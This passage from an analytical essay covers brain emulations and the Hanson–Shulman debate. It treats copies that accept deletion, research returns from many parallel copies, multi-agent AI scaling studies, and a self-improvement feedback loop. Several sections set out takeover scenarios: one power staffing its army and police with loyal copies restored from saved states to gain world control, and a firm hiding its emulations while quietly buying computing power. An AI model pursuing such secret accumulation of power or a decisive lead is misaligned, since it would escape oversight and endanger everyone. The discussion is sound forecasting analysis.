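Saved states would help with daily work too. People's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An operator could save an emulation at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start every short task with a fresh copy of that state, deleting the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

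Each restart erases what the copy has just learned, which is a serious drawback in research. For longer projects, Shulman suggested letting a copy study the problem, saving it, and running duplicates of the saved version on the subtasks. At least one copy would still have to keep its memories long enough to combine the results.

| Cost of a human workforce | What happens with copies |
|---|---|
| Education | One course of training serves every copy in a specialism |
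| Recruitment and induction | Nearly disappears, since a new copy can start with full knowledge of the project |
| Sleep and fatigue | Largely disappears for short tasks, but returns when a copy must remember a long project |
| Wages | Fall towards the cost of computers and energy if owners compete |
| Management and checking | Remains, and grows with the number of copies |
| Laboratories and materials | Remains |

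### Why copies might accept deletion

These methods work best if copies don't mind being deleted. Shulman's paper is about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Some people might not think of deletion as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On this view, deletion followed by replacement with last night's copy might be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Shulman pointed out that the question was about a person's successor, not about copies that exist side by side.

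Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers may accept death for their country. Companies could look for either attitude when choosing templates and strengthen it through training.

Shulman expected competition to favour people whose copies would form superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion to serve shared aims. Owners would keep adding copies of a skilled emulation until its wages fell to the cost of its hardware. A group with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also profit more easily from better training methods. A company that sold improved workers would need courts to stop customers from copying them, whereas members of a superorganism would limit their own copying.

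Countries would face the same pressure, because a government that banned these practices might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman also imagined a war in which the side that struck first would destroy its enemy but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new computers, so it might be much more willing to attack.

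He thought superorganisms would make it easier for a single power to gain control of the world. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal person, regularly restoring them from a saved state, as in his 2008 scenario. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

But superorganisms might also help rival powers keep agreements. Two states could form inspection teams from copies loyal to each side, let them send only short public messages, and return them to a saved state after each inspection. Neither state would then need to fear that the inspectors would leak its secrets. Such agreements could limit the competition that would otherwise push owners into risky experiments on emulated minds.

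### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that shared values help people coordinate, but thought they were expensive to maintain in large groups. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong within a small team and much weaker across a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences costs money. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

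He also thought that relying on brief copies of one central emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves against theft or enslavement by other people's copies. He expected all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and thought they would coordinate slightly better for that reason, but he saw no reason for this to spread to the whole of civilisation.

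His point about merging is strong for research, because the purpose of research is to learn things nobody knew before. It is weaker for police or soldiers, whose employer may want them to stay exactly alike. The disagreement matters more for who would hold power than for the pace of change, because under either Shulman's loyalty or Hanson's contracts, an owner could copy an expert, use the copies briefly and delete them.

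### A million copies and the exponent λ

Economists have a standard way to describe how research responds to extra researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version that goes back to Jones in 1995:

rate of progress = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology already reached and E is the research effort. The constant θ sets the scale, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort adds up when people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, usually because researchers duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating.

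At a given level of technology, N equally good copies therefore produce N^λ times as much as one.

| λ | Effect of doubling the copies | Output of a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 250 times one copy |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 16,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 times |

A million copies would do a million times the research only if λ were 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats 1 as the upper limit. Forecasters of automated AI research have used 0.7, with 0.4 as about the lowest plausible value. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the economic evidence, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which fits a value well below 1. Nobody has been able to copy a scientist, so all these figures are based on ordinary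 researchers or on judgement.

Comparing the copies with a single researcher also overstates the gain. If a field already had 10,000 researchers and a company added a million copies of equal ability, total effort would rise 101 times. Progress would then speed up about 6 times at λ = 0.4, 10 times at λ = 0.5 and 32 times at λ = 0.75. If progress depended on the field's best 100 people, and the copies were all as good as them, the relevant effort would rise 10,000 times and the pace 100 times at λ = 0.5. The choice of whom to copy could therefore matter a great deal. The first computers to run emulations might hold only thousands of them, so gains of this size would probably come later.

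A low λ also favours speed over numbers. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the work consists entirely of thinking. A million copies at human speed do 1,000 times the work of one. If the same computers instead run 200,000 copies at five times human speed, they do about 2,200 times as much, because running a copy faster multiplies its output without adding anyone to the team.

### Can history reveal λ?

The historical record of science is hard to interpret. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant said he had counted significant advances on four lists. By his count, advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and he guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, which would put λ close to zero.

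Another participant, who had done experiments on graphene, thought researchers had made the easy discoveries first. The first graphene experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but a few years later a publishable result required a delicate stack of materials. In the formula, this is an effect of β, not λ. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, as the first participant's theory seemed to imply it would.

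A large group of copies could still start fast if β were high, though its progress would slow over time, whereas a low λ would limit the group from its first day.

Even a correct estimate of λ for human science might not hold for a million copies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the usual formula lets progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. A field can use only so many researchers at any moment, and raising that limit itself takes research.

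Trammell thinks automated researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people. New ones would not need years of education, and neither would new emulations. Automated researchers would also presumably not leave to found a competitor. He expects a large one-time gain from such advantages. To measure where the limit lies, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period.

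### Measurements from AI agents

Agents that run on the same AI model are the closest thing to copied workers that anyone can study today. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all of them instances of the same model. They share files and a message board.

The researchers found that lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, which means eight specialists wrote about four times as much as one. On tasks with a fixed specification it was 0.31, which means they wrote a little under twice as much. Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

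These exponents look like λ but are only a rough guide to it. More code does not necessarily mean better software. The count also leaves out the chief executive, so output exactly proportional to the size of the whole team would have given an exponent of about 0.73. A trend across one to eight specialists is also weak evidence about how much a million would produce.

In the same work, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole group achieved about four-fifths of the group's gain in test scores, but the group reached similar scores about three times sooner. Copying can therefore save calendar time even when it barely improves the final answer.

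Other studies also find diminishing returns. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents whose performance formula contains the logarithm of the number of agents. If such a curve held far beyond the data, going from a thousand agents to a million might only double that term. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some teams rose at first and then fell as agents joined, while the amount of text they produced grew with the square of their number. Performance suffered most on logic problems, because redundant or conflicting arguments disrupted long chains of reasoning.

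*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) finds that coordination brings less benefit once a single agent is already good at the task. Copies of an exceptional researcher might show the same pattern on routine problems. But unlike tests with a maximum score, unsolved scientific problems leave even an exceptional researcher plenty of room to do better.

The most impressive result from a large group is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The effort took 2.7 million messages. Nearly 100 agents had earlier settled a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Groups of this size can do important research, but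 OpenAI gives no result for a smaller group on the main problem, so we can't tell how much the last 9,000 agents added.

How well agents cooperate also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that tried to build a computer game. As teams grew, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the shared program, with a steep drop for two older models. Agents running some newer models avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, really collaborated and also had a high share of its changes accepted. The loss from adding agents therefore depends partly on how skilled they are at working together, and it can shrink.

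### Shared blind spots

Identical workers tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the program the same name. When another group had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

Duplication wastes effort, but shared mistakes can be worse because agreement among copies looks like confirmation. A standard formula in statistics shows how little it may be worth. If N judgements of equal quality have errors with a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as this number of independent judgements:

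N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent experts, and a million are worth ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a related measurement for AI teams, using a small trial to estimate how many agents contribute independent evidence. In some cases this number has a fixed upper limit.

The ceiling applies when everyone judges the same question, so it matters less when each copy has a separate job. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and checking one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned sections independently found 21. The coordinated group used about four times as much text and could search more widely, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the areas both covered. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists,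 so identical agents found very different flaws when they divided the work differently.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, but each agent had private information that pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases.

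A larger population may strengthen a shared bias. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a game in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some populations settled on a word that their members disliked when acting alone. Outcomes became more predictable as populations grew, though the size at which one word became almost certain to win ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

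Variety helps groups solve problems. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that as agents are added, mixed groups keep improving for longer than groups of identical agents. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. To increase variety, OpenAI's researchers asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. They also encouraged different approaches and later passed the most useful findings between groups.

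### From AI agents to copied people

An emulation company could use the same methods and scan several researchers with different strengths. Its copies would have some advantages over present AI agents. They would know how to work with colleagues for years, as their templates did, whereas Anthropic finds that agents still struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers. Copies would also become less alike over time, because a year in a different laboratory changes what a person knows and how they approach problems. Agents on the same model differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have read.

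This natural variety would disappear if the company kept restoring its copies from one saved state. Shulman proposed doing this to keep the copies' loyalties fixed, but it would also preserve their blind spots. A company that wanted original research would have to let its copies run long enough to develop different views, and accept that some might come to disagree with the company.

Communication could be harder for copied people than for AI. In Zarov and colleagues' experiment, any agent could read a full record of a teammate's work. Emulations would have to talk and write as people do, unless someone learned to read thoughts from the emulation software. Their common background would make misunderstandings rarer, but each copy would still have to learn what 10,000 others had discovered that morning.

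Estimates of λ for human science are based on researchers who differ from one another and take decades to train. Copies of a single person would lack that variety but would not each need training, so their λ could be higher or lower than the human figure. The AI experiments suggest it would be higher for work that divides into many separate searches and lower for work in which all the copies must reason about the same question.

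## Emulations that make emulation cheaper

Emulated researchers could improve the software that runs them. If they halved the computing power an emulation needs, the same computers could run twice as many researchers, who could then look for further savings. Hanson and Shulman argued about this feedback loop in November 2008, in posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected. Hanson and Shulman both expected cheap emulations to transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether the loop would let one project leave everyone else behind.

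### Hanson's race

Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" was the debate's word for very rapid self-improvement) begins with how emulation projects would be funded. A project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but nobody able to spend that much would believe in it. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Few investors tolerate ten years of losses, so most projects would fail within a decade, and the others would learn what to avoid. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

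Hanson found it hard to see how the winner of a race to emulate a brain could be much more than a year ahead. He could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, and news of a success would attract enormous investment, even if the first emulation was very expensive. The winner would then try to make its emulation cheaper by cutting corners in the software while checking that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, after which further savings would soon become hard to find. A few key insights would help a lot, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements. The first project to build an accurate emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not be the first to make emulations very cheap.

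This scenario also includes the feedback loop, with owners assigning fast emulations to improve emulation software and computer chips. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up as a result and then settle into a new, faster growth rate. The leading firm might earn trillions, and the leading country might dominate as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but neither could take over the world.

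Hanson's precedent was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team built tools partly to help them build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a team can use its output in its next round of work. By that measure, emulation feeds back into further work much faster than Engelbart's tools did, because each saving directly produces more researchers.

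### Shulman's equation

Shulman replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He thought the crucial moment would come when an emulated engineer cost less to run than a comparable human engineer cost to hire. From then on, computers would limit the project's research, and the supply of experts would not. He defined three quantities:

- s, the stock of knowledge, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation.
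- h, the hardware base, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. Shulman treats it as fixed in the short run.
- e, the efficiency level, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on s.

The project therefore has h × e emulated researchers, and each adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman did not give a formula for e(s). A simple choice is e = k × s^r, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly research increases the number of emulations a computer can run. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles that number. If r is 0.5, it multiplies the number by about 1.4, and if r is 2, by four.

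Dividing both sides of the equation by s^r and integrating gives the path over time. The path is easiest to read in terms of T = s₀ / (h × e₀), the time the first emulated researchers would need to repeat all the work done so far. The subscript zeros mark starting values.

| Returns to research | Efficiency after time t, as a multiple of e₀ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | (1 + (1 − r)t/T)^(r/(1 − r)) | Grows forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last |
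| r equal to 1 | exp(t/T) | Doubles at regular intervals of 0.69 T |
| r above 1 | (1 − (r − 1)t/T)^(−r/(r − 1)) | Each doubling is quicker, and the formula reaches infinity at t = T/(r − 1) |

Suppose making emulations affordable took 2,000 engineers ten years, or 20,000 researcher-years in total, and the project can now run 2,000 emulated engineers. T is then ten years. The next table shows how long the emulated engineers would take to make emulations cheaper if the human engineers stopped work.

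| r | Twice as efficient | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 years | 180 years | About 20,000 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 6.8 years | 9.7 years |

### What ten times the hardware would do

Shulman claimed that steady doubling requires a very specific function e(s), which differs for each value of h. He wrote that self-improvement would slow to a crawl with much less hardware and explode immediately with ten times more. A commenter on the original post asked whether anyone could explain this using equations.

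The equation as written does not support the claim. Hardware multiplies the whole right-hand side, so a tenfold increase in h cuts every time in the table to a tenth but leaves the shape of the curve the same. If r is 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals with any amount of hardware, and adding more only shortens the intervals. If r is 0.5, growth slows down however many computers the project owns.

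Compressing time could still be enough for a fast takeoff. Shulman imagined a government giving the project a large share of the country's server farms, which would allow many millions of copies. Even two million emulations would reduce T in the example from ten years to less than four days if progress sped up in proportion to the number of researchers. But researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. If a thousand times as many researchers made progress only 32 times as fast (λ = 0.5), they would need about four months.

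Millions of copies also seems high for a project whose emulations have only just come down to the cost of human workers. At $2 an hour each, the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 would rent for $80 million an hour. If an emulation cost $200 an hour, as a senior knowledge worker does, those chips could run 400,000 emulations. A government that controlled a quarter of the chips could run 100,000, which is still 50 times the human team in the example, so Shulman's argument still holds with the smaller numbers.

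A private firm would need another way to get computers. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* suggests the firm could sell music, books and games made by sped-up emulations, without revealing who made them, and spend the profits on more emulated research. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously. But Shulman thought it absurd to expect governments to leave such a firm alone if they knew what it had.

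### Adding human researchers

The equation leaves out people, who would do most of the work while emulations were scarce. If n human researchers continue alongside the emulations, it becomes:

ds/dt = n + h × e(s)

Extra hardware now speeds up the emulations but not the people, so it does more than speed up the whole process uniformly. In the next table, 2,000 human engineers keep working and r is 2.

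| Emulated engineers at the start | Until they match the humans' output | Until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69 years | 147 years |
| 200 | 15 years | 40 years |
| 2,000 | Matched from the start | 7.9 years |
| 20,000 | Ahead from the start | 1 year |

With 20 emulations, progress depends on human effort for decades, much like ordinary engineering, while with 20,000 the feedback loop drives most of it from the first day. This version fits Shulman's summary better than his equation does. He wrote that diminishing returns might use up each gain when the hardware base is small, but that a large base would cause an explosion. However, a large hardware base can't make up for poor returns. If r were 0.5, having more computers would mean that emulations did most of the work sooner, but progress would still slow down afterwards.

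The date when emulations overtake humans is a form of Bostrom's crossover. *Superintelligence 6* uses a simple model to compare two projects that each start at a tenth of the world's size and grow at the same initial pace. One supplies all its own inputs, while the world does most of the work of improving the other. The self-sufficient project takes off far sooner and more abruptly. An emulation project would fall between the two, because its emulations could do the engineering but it would still need chips and electricity from the outside world.

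### How cheap emulation could become

Efficiency can't rise forever, because a program that thinks like a person has to do some minimum amount of computation. Once e reaches its maximum, further research still adds knowledge, but the number of researchers grows only when the project gets more hardware. Suppose r is 2, T is ten years, and emulations can become at most 100 times more efficient. Without human help, efficiency reaches that limit after nine years and stops rising, one year before the formula would have reached infinity. A real project would probably slow down as it approached the limit.

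The gap between the computation a detailed simulation needs and the useful computation the brain does gives a rough limit on further reductions. After the known software improvements, a detailed simulation that can learn still needs roughly 6 × 10^17 operations a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. By his central estimate, the computation could fall by a further factor of 600, with a plausible range of 6 to 60,000.

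Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough for some program to match the brain's performance, whether or not that program remained a copy of one person. He stresses that his methods do not reveal the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. A new kind of mind might therefore need much less than 10^15 FLOP/s, while a faithful copy might need much more.

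His estimate also leaves out memory, which accounts for most of an emulation's hardware. Storing each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses in a single byte would fill the memory of about 2,100 H100 chips, and one byte is optimistic because the program must also record where each synapse leads. Deleting nine synapses in ten would reduce that to about 210 chips, roughly a hundredth of the central estimate of 20,000. To achieve that saving, engineers would also have to simplify the neurons enough for so few chips to run them at the required speed. A machine with just enough processing power for Carlsmith's 10^15 could store only about one bit for every 18 synapses. Nobody knows whether a person's memories and skills could survive such compression.

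At $2 per chip per hour, the 210-chip emulation would cost about $420 an hour, still twice the cost of a senior knowledge worker. Software savings alone might therefore not be enough to start Shulman's loop, and they might be mostly used up before it began. If the total possible saving was 1,000-fold and human engineers needed a 200-fold saving to make emulations competitive with human wages, emulated engineers would have only a fivefold saving left to find. If cheaper chips had closed most of the gap with wages instead, nearly all the software savings would still be available. A late emulation on cheap hardware would therefore start a much stronger feedback loop than an early one on expensive hardware.

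The size of the efficiency gains also made Yudkowsky suspect that engineers who could find them could upgrade the emulated mind. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, he compared the problem to emulating a bird. He wrote that the claim that someone could make the copy several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it works is much stronger than the claim that someone could copy the bird.

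The known savings count against him at first, because a program can skip idle synapses without anyone knowing what they contribute to thought. But to make the last few hundredfold reduction, from 6 × 10^17 operations a second to 10^15, engineers would probably have to learn which details of the brain matter to thinking, and that knowledge might well help them change a mind as well as compress it.

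A limit on how far emulations can improve would not limit other forms of machine intelligence. Shulman asked whether emulations would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month if they could study for a hundred subjective years in eight hours and then split into a million fast copies. Hanson replied that his scenario deliberately assumed no other form of machine intelligence, and that he left that possibility to other posts.

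### Whether the returns would last

Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance describes the same process. Optimisation power is the research effort, n + h × e. Recalcitrance is the research needed to raise efficiency by one unit, which is proportional to s^(1 − r). As research accumulates, recalcitrance rises if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is above 1.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall after the first human emulation and later rise again. In the model, this means that r would start above 1 and end below it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he thought new ways of organising emulations would help to lower recalcitrance, while restrictive laws could raise it. He gives no numbers for either stage, so we can't tell from his account how much cheaper emulations would become before recalcitrance rose again.

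The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He accepts that the first improvements to an emulation might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to be powerful and sustained enough to produce a superintelligence. He argues that researchers in almost every field find the easy ideas first. For example, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one by the 2000s.

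Bostrom illustrated an explosion by supposing that a constant research effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. If the system then takes over its own improvement, its capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that the effort behind past progress was never constant. In his most useful example, computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital.

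That is a good objection to Bostrom's illustration, but the same figures suggest that returns in chip research were high. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period, while the 18-fold rise in effort was only about four doublings. If the accumulated stock of research grew at roughly the same rate as the yearly effort, r was about 5, far above 1, the value at which growth starts to accelerate. Growth can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, if each idea produces enough extra researchers.

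Chips had much further to improve than emulation software probably does. Twenty-one doublings multiply chip capacity about two million times, whereas emulations might become a few hundred or a few thousand times more efficient. Thorstad's doubts about whether growth can be sustained therefore weaken the case for the emulation loop more than his evidence of falling productivity does. He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. This hardly applies to the loop, because doubling e doubles the number of human-level researchers, regardless of its effect on each one's intelligence.

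Economists who study AI software ask the same question about returns. If better software lets the same computers run proportionally more automated researchers, then in Epoch AI's formula the percentage rate of progress is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A is the level of technology, λ measures the gains from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, each tenfold improvement must make the next percentage gain less than five times as hard. On Thorstad's figures for chips, the next gain became only about 1.6 times as hard.

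Estimates for AI software would be a poor guide to emulation even if economists could agree on them. AI developers can replace a model's whole design if a new one does better on tests, but emulation engineers have to keep the same person sane through every change, and some faults might appear only after a long time. A fault that took a subjective year to appear would take ten weeks to show up in an emulation running at five times human speed. Engineers could test thousands of shortcuts at once, but any that depended on earlier ones would have to wait until those had been tested. If each round of testing doubled efficiency, a hundredfold saving would take about 16 months, even with unlimited researchers. At 1,000 times human speed, each round would take about nine hours, and testing would no longer be much of an obstacle.

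### Whether one project could keep the gains

Hanson's main objection was economic and did not depend on the value of r. In the exchange with Shulman, he argued that owning emulations that sell for more than they cost makes a firm rich, but that being good at making emulations does not necessarily make it good at making cheaper ones. He added that other rich firms can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices while its rivals paid retail, and that this advantage would compound.

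Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers will pay $200. A firm that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $200 an hour in revenue, so the engineer costs the firm as much as it would cost a customer. Hanson added that if buying from oneself were a great advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it, but conglomerates tend to suffer from inefficient internal pricing.

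His argument is sound if the firm can rent out every hour at the full price. It weakens if the market can't absorb 100,000 new engineers at once, because the last few thousand might earn little more than the $50 they cost to run. It fails if the firm keeps its emulations secret, because the firm gives up no rental income by using hours it would not have sold. Shulman argued that secrecy could be profitable. Selling the technology would expose it to copying and drive down profits, while waiting would let the firm improve a product that nobody else had. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only services.

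Miller raised another objection to the idea of a self-reinforcing lead. He argued that a rival with worse emulations could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to make a profit eventually, so the leader would gain no financial advantage from its earnings. Shulman replied that lenders must be able to enforce repayment, and they might not manage this against a firm whose research had succeeded on the scale he imagined. Money would also not immediately give the rival the leader's software or trained engineers.

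The value of a lead therefore depends on how fast efficiency grows and how soon rivals learn the leader's methods. The following figures assume that efficiency doubles at regular intervals.

| Time for efficiency to double | Advantage from a one-year lead | Advantage if rivals copy each improvement after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.1 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.1 times |
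| 3 months | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | About 4,000 times | 4 times |

Hanson's one-year lead would be unimportant in the first row and could be decisive in the last. A ceiling on efficiency would limit the leader's advantage. If emulations could become only 100 times more efficient, no leader could be more than 100 times ahead on software, and a rival a year behind on the same path would eventually catch up unless the leader had used that year to stop it.

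Hanson thought information would leak fast enough to keep leads small. In his view, humans gained a vast advantage over other animals because innovations could not easily pass between species, while farmers and industrialists gained far smaller leads because others could copy their methods. Shulman answered that military organisations and firms such as Google often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He argued that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and that it kept its secrets better from Nazi Germany. Copies of one carefully chosen engineer might be even less likely to leak secrets, but a rival could still steal the emulation files, which would contain the engineer's knowledge as well as the software.

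Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about who would own the first cheap emulations. Hanson pictured firms adopting them as they would any technology that lowers costs. Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology in private hands. A government could keep its emulations off the market and give them computers rent-free, so the lost revenue Hanson pointed to would have little influence on its decisions. It would still have to keep its work secret long enough to use its lead. If efficiency doubled only every seven years, then even after a decade of perfect secrecy, its rivals' emulations would cost less than three times as much as its own.

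## Making an emulated mind smarter

More efficient software lets an owner run more emulations, but each is only as smart as the brain it was copied from. Emulations therefore stay at human level until someone improves the emulated mind itself. How soon that happens depends largely on how well engineers must understand a brain before they can improve it.

### Copying without understanding

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can port it without knowing how the program works. Similarly, engineers who could predict how each neuron responds to its inputs could run a person's brain without knowing how it plans or reasons, so they would have little idea how to improve it.

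Hanson later made the comparison more pessimistic. A compiler turns the readable source code that programmers write into object code, a long list of machine instructions without names or explanations. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asks readers to imagine having only the object code of dozens of tangled old financial programs. It would be very hard to work out from this how to build a general financial system, and he thinks brain scans present the same problem.

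In a blog post, *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he suggests how brains became so tangled. A programmer who needs a new function can open a blank file and write a module, a part that depends as little as possible on the rest. Brains evolved under tight limits on volume and energy, so new abilities had to make efficient use of existing tissue. The result is well integrated but hard to take apart. For example, a technician can add memory to a PC without changing the processor because computers keep memory separate from processing, but brains have no such division. Another of his posts, *A Tangled Task Future*, points out that a task typically draws on many brain regions, so improving one region might do little for the task and could disrupt others.

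In the 2016 exchange with Hanson, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that brains would be much easier to modify than old software because they consist of distinct modules and organise themselves from a small number of principles. He noted that brain-machine interfaces can already move a limb with a few hundred electrodes, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson replied that one example doesn't make the brain more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether its organising principles are few. Movement is also an easier case because engineers can observe the output. The signals for a half-formed idea would be much harder to identify.

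The disagreement resembles an older one in neuroscience, over whether the brain is mainly a collection of specialised modules that evolved separately or a general learner that acquires most of its abilities. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* favours the general learner, and cites the success of AI systems that use simple learning algorithms as indirect support. If that view is right, a better learning rule might improve many abilities at once, whereas engineers would have to find improvements one by one if Hanson is right.

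### Methods that stop at human level

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, he says, because getting better at it doesn't make our children likely to be geniuses. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because better scans and neuron models only bring the copy closer to the original brain.

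Developers who reach human level with machine learning can probably go past it by continuing the same work, which is improving the algorithm or training the system for longer.

Chalmers concludes that emulation cannot lead beyond human intelligence without another method. But he expects emulation to speed up the search for one, because researchers could modify emulated brains or learn from them how thinking works. He argues that greater-than-human intelligence would follow human-level AI of any kind within decades. The need for another method is a good reason to expect a pause at human level, but it gives little indication of whether the pause would last one year or thirty.

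Gains might also shrink after a first success. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% gain in intelligence enables only a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

### Testing changes on copies

Engineers who don't understand how an emulated mind works can still try to improve it by changing something, testing the result and keeping what works. They can test many copies at once, so they are limited more by how long each test takes than by how many tests they need. The durations below are illustrative.

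| What the test is meant to detect | Subjective time | Clock time at 5 times human speed | Clock time at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on puzzles | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Faster learning of a new skill | 3 months | 18 days | 2 hours |
| Lasting sanity and better research | 1 year | 10 weeks | 9 hours |
| Normal development from infancy | 20 years | 4 years | 1 week |

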